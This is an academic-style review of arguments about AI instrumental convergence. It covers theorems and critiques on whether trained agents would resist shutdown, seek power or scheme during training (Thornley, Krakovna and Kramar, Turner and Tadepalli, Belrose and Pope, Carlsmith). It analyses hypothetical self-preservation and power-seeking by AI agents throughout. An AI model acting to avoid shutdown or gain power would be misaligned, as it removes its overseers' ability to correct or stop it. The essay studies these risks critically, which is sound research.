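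This refutes the strongest reading of the argument, on which only a planner could behave like one. Defenders of the view reply that a planner still had to discover the behavior. The copy learned it from recordings, and its knowledge is roughly limited to what they show. If a new owner can stop the robot from her phone, the planner has some chance of working out what the phone does. The copy will block her only if holding a phone happens to look enough like walking toward a switch.

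Copying by rote also quickly requires an enormous table. A building with twenty doors, each open or shut, has just over a million possible arrangements (2^20). A table of routes needs a correct first move for every combination of arrangement, starting room and destination, whereas a route-finder needs only a map and the current state of the doors. If a network far smaller than the table finds good routes through arrangements that were not in its training data, it has presumably learned something that works like the map.

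*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result about agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals with several steps. If such an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of simple tasks, it must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. An algorithm can recover an approximation of that model from the agent's policy, and the approximation improves as the agent performs better or handles more complex goals.

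The theorem supports the claim that the agent has a predictive model, but not that it represents goals. The agent's tasks come from outside, so it need not favour any outcome when it has no task. The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to choose actions. The algorithm derives the model from the policy, so even a huge lookup table would count as containing one if it performed well enough. Still, if a network of realistic size keeps finding useful means in situations unlike its training, the best explanation is probably that it predicts consequences. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that planning is strictly necessary, but it is enough for most forecasts about real systems.

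### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

A network that plans toward a represented goal still may not seek survival or resources to a worrying degree. In Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, only one group of prerequisites for an AI to attempt a takeover concerns its capacity to plan in pursuit of goals. The others concern the content of its goals and the incentives it faces.

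How useful survival is to an agent depends heavily on the scope of its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but Ngo and colleagues observe that survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee. They are mostly concerned with *broadly-scoped* goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales or in unprecedented situations. They expect such goals partly because restrictions may be harder to represent. They suggest that training might favour "follow instructions" over "follow instructions up to a particular time step" because it is simpler, but they have not established this.

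Thorstad breaks the argument for dangerous power-seeking into claims of increasing strength:

- **Goal Realization:** several things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

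Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He does want his monthly salary, so an agent can represent goals, plan well and pursue some power without doing anything close to what the third claim describes.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a nation-state may seek power without obliterating its rivals, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. They are sympathetic to the idea that AIs might likewise want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction.

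The usual argument for the third claim is that developers will deploy misaligned agents, and that these agents will seek catastrophic amounts of power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it isn't dangerous. The argument works only if agents care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs the harm. He grants that training can misspecify rewards and that learned goals can misgeneralize, but he thinks broad training and moral understanding make extreme cases much less likely.

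To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best language model, whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognise and state the objection, but it is weak evidence about whether the choices of a system acting on its own over a long task would depend on those reasons.

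Thorstad also objects to using the power theorems to reach the third claim. His example replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large cluster of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem about preserving options implies that for most reward functions, entering it is at least as likely to be optimal as staying out. So either designers have an easy way to get agents out of the way, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. Thorstad prefers the second answer, but it means we can no longer use the number of states to predict what the agent will do.

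That seems right, and it favours the view that the explanation has to come from the agent's own goal. Extra states make a region attractive to a planner only if the planner ranks some of them above others. Thorstad makes a similar point about the proofs, which define "most" by shuffling rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, and someone who helps an old lady across the street didn't narrowly escape having the reversed values that favour robbing her. Training shaped the agent's values, and it was never likely to produce some of the shuffled versions. It was likely to produce a few of them, however, as with the agent that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening boxes, a wrong goal very close to the right one.

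### What agents with random goals would do

In a draft he posted on GreaterWrong, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow makes a distinction similar to Thorstad's, between power being valuable to have and power being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because the time it would take and the risk of failure outweigh the benefit. He grants that his imagined superintelligence, Sia, has desires, though he thinks it is fair to ask why an intelligent system must have any. He also grants that we should treat those desires as randomly drawn, and then works out what she would choose.

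In a single choice between two acts, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, biases can appear. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or offer more choices later.

The bias against chance comes from averaging. If an act is certain to lead to one outcome, its value is a single random draw. If an act is equally likely to lead to any of four outcomes, its value is the average of four draws, which will usually fall near the middle. With several acts to choose from, an act whose value tends to be near the middle is less likely to have the highest value.

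The bias toward later choices arises because more of the possible plans involve waiting. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for a hundred days. She must take exactly one, and taking it ends the game. Of her 100 possible plans, 99 begin with waiting. If her desires are random and she can commit to a plan, she has a 99 percent chance of waiting on the first day.

Neither bias amounts to a desire for survival or resources. If Sia is a disruptive presence, her survival might leave more to chance than her death would. Plans that gain power tend to be more numerous but also less predictable, so one bias favors them and the other counts against them. When asked in an online discussion which bias would be stronger in a particular case, Gallow replied that he had no idea.

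*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a planner could represent a goal and let someone change it without making any mistake in reasoning. This is compatible with Gallow's finding of a bias toward preserving desires, since a tendency across random desires is not a requirement on every rational agent.

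Tarsney (2025) offers a partial defence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* His agents maximize expected utility in a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. He models ignorance of their goals with a random utility function. Its distribution treats all outcomes alike, gives every region of possible utility functions positive probability, and gives zero probability to the agent valuing all outcomes equally.

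He takes power to be the range of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If its range extends beyond the other's in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1.

Suppose an agent values three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. In the weaker position it can only accept an equal chance of each, which is worth 0.5. In the stronger position it can also move a tenth of the probability from any outcome to any other. Moving that tenth from the worst outcome to the best raises the value to 0.6. The agent would accept any risk below one in six of ending up with the worst outcome to reach the stronger position, because at one in six the gamble is worth (1 − 1/6) × 0.6 = 0.5, the same as the weaker position. An agent that ranked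 the outcomes in the reverse order would take the same risk to reach the same position.

Survival roughly fits this definition because a dead agent has only one lottery, and a living agent could usually produce much the same result by doing nothing. Resources such as money or computing power fit it if they make an agent better at achieving any goal, though Tarsney admits that this takes considerable idealization.

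Real choices rarely offer more of everything, so Tarsney also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, much as the power theorems compare one side of an environment with a copy of the other. A random agent is strictly more likely to choose one position over another if the first position's lotteries extend a relabelled version of the second's in every direction. This comparison covers more cases, but he proves that no ranking of this kind can cover them all.

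His proof uses two kinds of agent, and an example with four outcomes is enough to show how it works. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster is certain to succeed in the first position and has a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome has a 1/3 chance in the first and a 1/2 chance in the second. Which position gives more power, in a sense that predicts choices, therefore depends on what sort of goals the agent is likely to have.

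The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of getting nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents in Tarsney's framework would be tempted to seek such power unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to sacrifice a great deal. In a world of many competing agents, where a bid for power is risky and means giving up other things the agent values, he thinks instrumental convergence may have relatively little predictive value.

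He also leaves open how far gaining power means taking it from others. For example, if each person in a group of friends would defer to anyone who suggested a different pizza topping, then each of them has absolute power over the topping. And he doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. An agent could have an aversion to seeking power that outweighs the usefulness of power, although someone who knew nothing about its preferences would have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction.

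Tarsney's agents choose exactly as an ideal planner would, so his results apply naturally to a system that represents a goal and searches for ways to achieve it. But his definition of an expected-utility maximizer requires only that some utility function fit the agent's choices in every possible decision tree, so a system with no represented goal would satisfy it if its choices were consistent enough.

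## The view that consistent behaviour is enough

If a system acts just as an agent with a certain goal would, it may be equally hard to switch off whether or not it represents that goal internally. On this view, instrumental convergence requires only a policy that consistently fits some goal, including in situations that training did not cover.

### Attributing goals in order to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of attribution the *intentional stance*. It involves treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. People playing against a chess computer do this when they work out its strongest reply and expect it to make that move, because tracing the program would take far too long. Dennett held that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably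 and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires. He expected people to then interpret some of its internal states as representations, but he thought those states would count as representations because of their part in producing the behaviour.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that makes "acting as if" precise. It sets four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences are never circular. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which it prefers. Any agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

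Suppose a woman prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, and is indifferent between a guaranteed cup of tea and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of coffee and a 30 percent chance of water. If we set the utility of coffee at 1 and water at 0, the utility of tea must be 0.7. We get that number from her choices alone, and the theorem does not imply that she has it stored in her head.

Daniel Filan, an AI researcher who hosts the podcast AXRP, relies on this point to defend using reward functions to describe trained networks. He argues that a policy can be optimal for a reward function even if no part of the network could properly be labelled "reward". He compares this to momentum, which is useful in classical mechanics even if an object carries a label that misstates its momentum. Some networks have a component that estimates future reward during training, and the network's actions can be inconsistent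 with those estimates. Filan does not consider this an objection, because the description has to fit what the agent does.

Consistency may also give some reason to expect as-if goals. An essay from the research group AI Impacts reconstructs the usual argument that an agent does best by giving whatever it cares about consistent numerical values and maximizing the expected sum. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a cent for each exchange and end up with what it started with, three cents poorer. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that such considerations don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed, but the essay disputes this.

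### What consistency implies about an off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a result of this kind about shutdown, which Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains and criticizes. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and there is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. Trying to prevent a press lowers the chance of one to 10 percent, and trying to press the button raises it to 90 percent. The expected value is 7 for leaving the button alone, 9.4 for trying to prevent a press and 4.6 for trying to press it, so the agent tries to prevent a press.

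Thornley gets this result without assuming a full utility function. An agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, provided it meets several conditions. Its preferences must not be circular, and its ranking of two options must not depend on what else is available. It must prefer a higher chance of the better option, and must not mind if one outcome replaces another that it likes equally. It must not care about tampering with the button for its own sake. It must also decide what to do now by predicting what it would choose later.

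The condition about reasoning backward requires the agent to predict its later choices, unless we read it as requiring only that the agent behave as if it predicted them. On that reading, the agent would have to behave this way at every button it encounters, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that of a trained network.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to shut down. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it wants to eat it but drops it when he asks. An agent may also change its mind when asked to shut down, because a person who wants it off has probably noticed something wrong. If the request lowers the value of staying on from 10 to 2, the agent in the example will press the button itself. An agent that respects human preferences may also become averse to tampering with the button once someone has asked it to stop, and this aversion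 violates one of Thornley's conditions. So even a perfectly consistent agent may accept shutdown, depending on what it wants and believes.

### Krakovna and Kramar's proof

Krakovna and Kramar try to work out what a trained agent is likely to want. They start with the *training-compatible goals*, all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level during training. The training-compatible goals therefore include reward functions for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level.

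They then place the agent in a state it never visited in training. One action there leads with certainty to a shutdown state, which the agent cannot leave. The other actions lead to a region it also never visited in training. Some states in this region are *recurrent*, meaning that some policy is certain to bring the agent back to them after each visit. For a cleaning robot, being at the charger in a new house might be a recurrent state.

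The proof compares a single reward for shutting down with repeated rewards for visiting a recurrent state. A visit at step *t* has a weight of γ^(*t*−1), where γ is the discount rate, and the expected total of these weights is the *discounted visit count*, V. Suppose the agent can reach a recurrent state in two steps and return to it every four steps after that. V is then 0.9/(1 − 0.9^4), or about 2.6, at γ = 0.9, and about 0.53 at γ = 0.5. When γ is above roughly 0.72, V exceeds 1, so returning to the state repeatedly is worth more than a single visit on the next step.

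Now take a training-compatible reward function that makes shutdown optimal, and suppose that V exceeds 1. If we write *r*(off) for the reward on shutdown and *r*(state) for the reward on the recurrent state, and both are positive, then

*r*(off) ≥ *r*(state) × V > *r*(state)

because otherwise the agent would do better by visiting the recurrent state. Swap the two rewards. The agent can now collect at least *r*(off) × V by staying on, whereas shutting down earns only *r*(state), so shutdown is no longer optimal. With a reward of 5 on shutdown, 1 on the recurrent state and 0 elsewhere, shutting down was worth 5 and staying on about 2.6. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and staying on about 13.

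The swap involves only states that training never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new reward function is also training-compatible. If there are *n* recurrent states with V above 1, each reward function that favours shutdown has *n* partners that favour avoiding it. No two swaps produce the same partner, because the highest reward among shutdown and the *n* recurrent states began on shutdown, and its new location shows which swap to undo. Therefore, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the training-compatible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

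With nine such states, the proportion is 90 percent. If ten different rewards are shuffled among shutdown and the nine recurrent states, shutdown can be optimal only if it gets the highest reward, which happens in one shuffle out of ten. As γ approaches 1, every recurrent state the agent can reach counts toward *n*, so the proportion can rise further.

### What the proof assumes

Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

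- The agent learns a goal during training. They treat this as equivalent to learning a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training.
- The agent is equally likely to learn any training-compatible goal.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training. This is meant to represent a large change of circumstances.

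The requirement that rewards not be negative matters in practice, because developers often penalize each step to make an agent work quickly. Suppose every reward lies between −2 and −1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Staying on then yields a total discounted reward of at most −10, while shutting down yields at least −2, so shutdown is optimal however we rearrange the rewards.

The set-up also assumes that the agent can shut down and can reach the recurrent states, both with certainty, and that it acts optimally for its learned goal in a state it has never seen. Finally, it assumes that moving rewards around in the new region doesn't change which actions were best in training. This last assumption could fail if an action available in the training room led into that region.

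The proof also counts the shutdown reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model the agent receives it again at every later step. This can change the result. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent can reach a recurrent state on the third step and stay there, which gives a V of 8.1. If the reward is 1 for shutdown and 1.1 for the recurrent state, shutdown with a repeating reward is worth 10 and staying on is worth 8.9. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth 11 and staying on worth 8.1, so the agent still shuts down.

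In an online discussion of the power-seeking theorems, Elstner observed that the parameters in Turner and Tadepalli's result belong to the training procedure, and that Krakovna's work applies more directly to particular agents. The rewards in her proof cannot be the ones used in training. If the company had assigned a different reward to a house that no robot ever entered, the robot would have received the same rewards in the training room, and with the same random numbers, training would have produced the same network. Shuffling the rewards must therefore represent differences in what the agent learned, and these have to come from elsewhere, such as the network's starting weights or its architecture. Krakovna and Kramar don't explain how these factors determine which goal an agent learns, and use a random draw instead.

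### Turner, Filan and Krakovna on internal representation

Krakovna and Kramar define a learned goal as a set of internal representations of favoured and disfavoured outcomes. Turner objected when they posted the proof online. He saw no reason to expect a network to represent a number for each state, consistent with its past rewards, and maximize the discounted sum of those numbers. He offered to bet that a maze-solving network he had studied did not do this.

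Filan replied that the proof still works if we delete the remark about internal representations. It requires the agent's policy to be optimal for one of the training-compatible reward functions, which is possible even if the policy contains no reward function. He allowed that a very weak kind of representation is presumably necessary, in that someone could derive facts about the reward function from the policy. Krakovna agreed that the claim does not depend on an internal representation of the reward function. She said she had meant the phrase broadly, and she reworded the online version to refer to an implicit representation of desired features or concepts.

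Filan is right about the mathematics, since every step compares the returns of policies, and a lookup table could implement any of those policies. But without an internally represented goal, we lose a reason to believe one of the proof's assumptions. If a network encodes favoured outcomes and plans toward them, we can explain why it would choose well in a state it has never seen. When a network only acts as if it had a goal, we know it did so in training but need some other reason to expect it to continue. So the proof doesn't require internally represented goals, but they may matter a good deal to whether it applies to any actual system.

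Turner also argued that assuming a random draw leads to bad predictions. In training, the maze agent had always found its cheese in a five-by-five area at the top right. A training-compatible reward function could match the training reward in those mazes and reward only the bottom-left square in all others. Most functions in the set would not send the agent toward either the cheese or the top right, so a random draw would almost never produce the agent's actual behaviour, which was to favour both. Turner had predicted roughly this behaviour by assuming that a network develops motivations related to obvious correlates of past reward.

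Krakovna conceded that the training-compatible set does not predict how a network generalizes, at least when the new states are entirely separate from the old ones. She claimed that we can still predict a tendency to seek power without knowing which goal the agent has. She thought Turner's "motivations" might count as training-compatible goals in a broader sense, and she asked him to define them precisely. Turner granted that his theory needed more precision but said that people could still check its predictions. He also admitted that he had confused two criticisms. He accepted that power-seeking follows from the proof's assumptions, but objected that those assumptions are unlikely to hold. He still expected instrumental convergence from agents with the more piecemeal goals he had in mind, but he thought the proof gave no valid argument for it.

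The maze agent does not refute Krakovna's narrower claim, because a prediction based on a randomly drawn compatible goal could be wrong about where an agent will go and still right that it will avoid shutdown. But the maze agent does count against the 90 percent figure. If training heavily favours some compatible goals, the proportion of those goals that lead to avoiding shutdown could be higher or lower than 90 percent, and we cannot find out which by counting the whole set.

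### Every policy is optimal for something

The as-if view also faces a triviality problem. If an agent counts as having a goal whenever some reward function makes its policy optimal, then every agent has a goal, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including one that shuts the agent down at the first opportunity. Krakovna and Kramar's proof needs an exception for a similar case, a reward function that is zero everywhere, which is training-compatible with any behaviour and stays the same when two of its values are swapped.

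Excluding constant rewards does not solve the problem if rewards can depend on actions. We could give the rule-following cleaning robot, which drives forward whenever there is dirt ahead, a reward of 1 each time it follows its rules and 0 otherwise. Following its rules is then the only optimal policy, in the customer's house as well as in the training room. The robot is perfectly consistent, yet it keeps driving toward the dirt instead of trying to stop its owner from reaching the wall switch.

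The von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions can fail to rule out any behaviour in the same way. The agent that trades in a circle violates them if the outcomes are A, B and C. But if an outcome is a whole history of the world, we can say that the agent's favourite history is the one in which it makes three exchanges and loses three cents. Consistency lets us predict behaviour only if we restrict what the agent may care about.

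One fix is to require the goal to be simple, such as clean floors. The agents-and-devices measure formalises a similar idea by comparing how well a goal and a set of reflexes each account for the same behaviour. But a simple description that fits a system's behaviour in the training room may fail elsewhere, as it does for the rule-follower. Dennett's test has the same limitation, because a strategy that has predicted a system well may stop working when the system's circumstances change.

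### Probable and predictive

Shah turned this difficulty into two requirements for a notion of "objective". The notion is *probable* if there is a good argument that the systems people build will have objectives in that sense. It is *predictive* if knowing that a system has an objective, and how it behaves on a limited set of training data, would let us predict important parts of its behaviour in new situations. He considered several notions for large neural networks and found none that clearly meets both requirements.

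| What counts as the objective | Probable | Predictive |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function used in training | Yes | No |
| A metric that a circuit in the network uses to evaluate outcomes | No | Yes |
| Anything in the network that loosely resembles optimization toward a goal | Yes | No |
| Any function that the agent maximizes in all situations, even one that merely encodes its policy | Yes | No |
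| A simple function that the agent maximizes in all situations | No | Yes |
| A function that explains the agent's behaviour in training | Yes | No |

Krakovna and Kramar took the phrase "probable and predictive" in their title from Shah. Their training-compatible goals are the functions in the last row of the table. One such function predicts little because many others fit the same behaviour, so they ask what most of these functions have in common. This is a sensible way to get a prediction, but it works only if the goals that training is likely to produce have those features too.

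Shah would rather predict behaviour directly, without reference to objectives. Someone could argue, giving reasons, that an AI that did X in training will probably do Z in a certain new situation. For example, he is confident that the language model GPT-3 would continue an unfamiliar English sentence in English, and he can predict this without deciding what GPT-3 wants. He also thinks that ordinary talk of "trying" implies much less than the risk arguments need, since someone can be trying to win a game of chess without wanting to turn the universe into a chess computer.

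A commenter objected that the same reasoning would, absurdly, stop us from attributing goals to people. Shah replied that we have long experience of other people and can consult our own minds, neither of which helps much with an AI. We also understand that someone trying to advance her career has other concerns. Shah thinks the stories about power-seeking AI are plausible enough to justify work on alignment, but too weak to justify confidence that things will go badly. That seems a fair assessment of the as-if view as it stands, because consistent behaviour alone cannot show that a network will still act on its apparent goal when it faces a new kind of off switch.

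### Counting goals

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the inference that a type of goal is more probable because more goals of that type are possible. They criticise an argument that Carlsmith discusses about *schemers*, AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. Many different goals could motivate scheming, but an AI that gets high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, so training might seem more likely to produce a schemer. Krakovna and Kramar's argument has the same form.

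Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about addition. There are 100 million pairs of numbers below 10,000, and 19,999 possible sums. In the experiment they describe, researchers trained a network to add using 992 of these pairs. A function that gets all 992 right could give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008, so almost every such function is useless on new problems. If we reason by counting, we should expect the network to be useless on them too, but networks trained this way do generalize to new problems.

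Training can also reach the useless solutions. Another group deliberately trained networks to do well on their training data and badly on everything else. These networks had close to perfect training accuracy but scored less than 53 percent on new cases, where guessing would give 50 percent. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5 percent. Ordinary training evidently does not select at random from the functions that fit the data.

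The essay attributes the problem to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. In Krakovna and Kramar's proof, at least 90 percent of goals favour avoiding shutdown in a house with nine recurrent states. If we keep the same robot and house but describe the house more finely, with 99 states, the figure rises to 99 percent. If we merge all the states into one, "still running", it drops to 50 percent.

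Belrose and Pope also reject *goal realism*, the view that an AI's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour. They defend *goal reductionism*, the view that an AI learns heuristics that different contexts activate, and that people may describe the resulting pattern as a goal. They list Dennett among the philosophers who hold some form of this view. Reductionism is awkward for anyone who combines as-if goals with Krakovna and Kramar's proof. If a goal only summarises behaviour, training doesn't draw a goal at random and then derive the behaviour from it, so we might as well draw the behaviour at random. Suppose the new state offers four actions, one of which is shutdown. A random draw over policies that match in training gives shutdown a 25 percent chance, while a random draw over goals with nine recurrent states gives it at most 10 percent. A goal realist has a reason to prefer the second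 calculation that a reductionist lacks.

They think that even a system's explicit objective may be a poor guide to what it does. For example, a hospital planning system might ask a language model for many surgical plans, score each with a classifier trained to estimate the odds of a malpractice lawsuit, and pick the plan with the lowest score. As the number of plans grows, they expect the system to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier's training wouldn't lead it to give such a plan an extreme score. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that any scoring component is a goal, though a planner whose score depended on accurate predictions of future lawsuits would be more worrying.

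On the reductionist view, training only has to produce systems that behave well in every situation they are likely to meet, and such systems are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters. One online reply to the essay uses humans as a counterexample. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet fertility in South Korea has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Good behaviour in the old environment did not carry over to the new one, and calling the goal a mere summary does not solve that problem.

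Another reply defends counting, but counts programs instead of functions. Many different programs can compute the same function, and simpler functions have more of them. Suppose all programs are 20 bits long and the computer ignores whatever follows a stop mark. A rule that takes 8 bits leaves 12 free, so 4,096 programs implement it, while only 32 implement a rule that takes 15 bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules such as ordinary addition, and correctly predicts that networks will generalize. Belrose and Pope's side answered that weighting programs by length is a substantive assumption about what is likely, and no longer indifference. Either way, Krakovna and Kramar count reward functions, and a critic of the essay agreed in the same discussion that nobody should assume a uniform distribution over functions from states to numbers.

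Carlsmith's reply to Belrose and Pope concerns what to believe when we know very little. Suppose Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Carlsmith would put a high probability on Chinese. If he then learned that Bob had played golf the week before, although the city has far more cinemas than golf courses, he would not change his mind much about the restaurant. Similarly, if we learn that training avoids useless solutions to addition, we know that it favours some solutions over others, but we still need to know whether it disfavours schemers. A bias towards simplicity might even help schemers, if they can have simpler goals.

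This supports taking the possibility seriously, but not a specific figure such as 90 percent. Carlsmith describes the version of the argument he favours as not very rigorous, and he thinks direct evidence about what training tends to produce would quickly outweigh it. He also resists treating goals as mere summaries. In his example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and has a representation of how the ticket will help. If AI systems had goals only in a much thinner sense, he says, scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis. Belrose and Pope later explained that they were not denying that some AIs will be well described as having goals.

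### The albino snake

Thorstad makes a related criticism of Krakovna and Kramar. He calls their assumption of a random draw "Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward", and notes that it needs further work if there are infinitely many possible reward functions, since it is then unclear what "equally likely" means. He mainly objects that, under this assumption, training has no bearing on how an agent behaves in new situations. Suppose you come across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. You know not to steal it, and you would still know this if someone pointed out that you could also use it to scare children. An agent with a randomly drawn goal would be no more likely to walk away than to steal the snake, and each extra option would make walking away less likely.

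He argues that trained networks, by contrast, learn features such as theft and snakes, which they can recognize in new combinations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. Likewise, an agent that has seen shutdown requests in training could infer that it should honour a new one, especially if the person asking gives good reasons. He adds that Krakovna and Kramar do not try to show that their shutdown setting is common, or that the agents in it would cause a catastrophe.

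The objection succeeds against the random draw, and the maze agent supports it. But a network may not carry the lesson its developers intended over to a new situation. The dodger, the cleaning robot that learned to drive away from hands reaching for its switch, also applies its experience to new cases, and if its response generalizes broadly enough, it will avoid the owner at the wall. Whether a network learns to obey or evade shutdown requests depends on what training rewarded and which features the network picked up. Thorstad accepts that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests or catastrophic risks, and that including more of both could make systems safer.

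## The view that the training process or the task is enough

Most arguments for instrumental convergence start from what an agent wants or appears to want. One alternative is to start from the procedure that produced the agent's behaviour and ask how easily somebody could have steered that procedure to a different result. A more radical alternative is to start from the task and argue that most ways of succeeding at very hard tasks are dangerous, whoever carries them out. If either argument works, a network made entirely of heuristics could resist shutdown or gather resources without representing any goal internally.

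### Procedures that somebody could redirect

The 2021 theorem about optimal policies relied on counting reward functions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) argue that this counting argument does not depend on the agent being optimal. The argument works because swapping the rewards of two outcomes also changes which outcome the agent brings about, and the same is true of many procedures that do not optimize anything.

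They consider a decision procedure with an adjustable setting, θ. This can be a utility function, a reward function used in training, or simply a number. For each θ, the procedure brings about an outcome in a set X with probability p(X | θ). Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if a single way of shuffling θ reverses every setting that favours A. In symbols, there is a permutation φ such that

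if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ).

The procedure is *n-retargetable* if *n* permutations all do this, the procedure accepts the shuffled settings, and no two permutations ever produce the same setting, even from different starting points.

In their main example, Pac-Man can go left and immediately be killed by a ghost, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes, and the table shows what three kinds of agent do under each. The maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, and the minimizer picks the one with the lowest. The satisficer picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

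| Ghost, cherry, apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Dies | Survives | Even chance |
| 10, 0, 5 | Dies | Survives | Even chance |
| 5, 10, 0 | Survives | Survives | Even chance |
| 5, 0, 10 | Survives | Survives | Even chance |
| 0, 10, 5 | Survives | Dies | Survives |
| 0, 5, 10 | Survives | Dies | Survives |

The maximizer dies under two of the six assignments. Listing the utilities of the ghost, the cherry and the apple in that order, these are 10, 5, 0 and 10, 0, 5. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's turns them into 5, 10, 0 and 0, 10, 5, and swapping it with the apple's turns them into 0, 5, 10 and 5, 0, 10. These four assignments are all different and Pac-Man survives under each of them, so the maximizer is 2-retargetable from death to survival.

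The general proof is the same count. Among all the shufflings of a setting, let N_A be the number that favour A and N_B the number that favour B. Each of the *n* permutations turns the N_A settings that favour A into N_A settings that favour B, because a shuffle never merges two different settings into one. The *n* groups that result don't overlap, so

N_B ≥ *n* × N_A.

Ties aside, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the shufflings therefore favour B.

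This conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, so the main task is to show that a particular procedure meets it. Turner and Tadepalli show this for every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options, as long as B contains *n* copies of A. Such procedures include the minimizer in the table and an agent that takes the best of a few randomly drawn options. The satisficer barely shows the tendency, since two assignments favour survival, four are ties, and none favours death.

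The requirement about copies matters because having more options is not enough. Suppose an agent can either take one outcome for certain or choose between two gambles on the other two outcomes, one with odds of 7 to 3 and the other with odds of 3 to 7. If the utilities are 10, 9 and 0, the certain outcome is better when its utility is 10 or 9, because the better gamble then has an expected utility of at most 7. This is true for four of the six ways of assigning these utilities to the outcomes. Gallow's bias against leaving things to chance comes from the same averaging of utilities.

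The setting doesn't have to resemble a goal. One procedure in the paper takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and makes Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any of the other five numbers saves Pac-Man, so the procedure is 5-retargetable, although it involves no utilities or planning. A procedure that makes Pac-Man die whatever its setting isn't retargetable.

### Training as the procedure

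Training a network is also a procedure with a setting, in this case the reward function. Because chance affects training, each reward function produces a probability distribution over policies rather than a single policy. Turner and Tadepalli state explicitly that retargetability is a property of this training process, while power-seeking is a property of the resulting policy. The trained network need not be easy to redirect, nor contain anything that could be given a new target.

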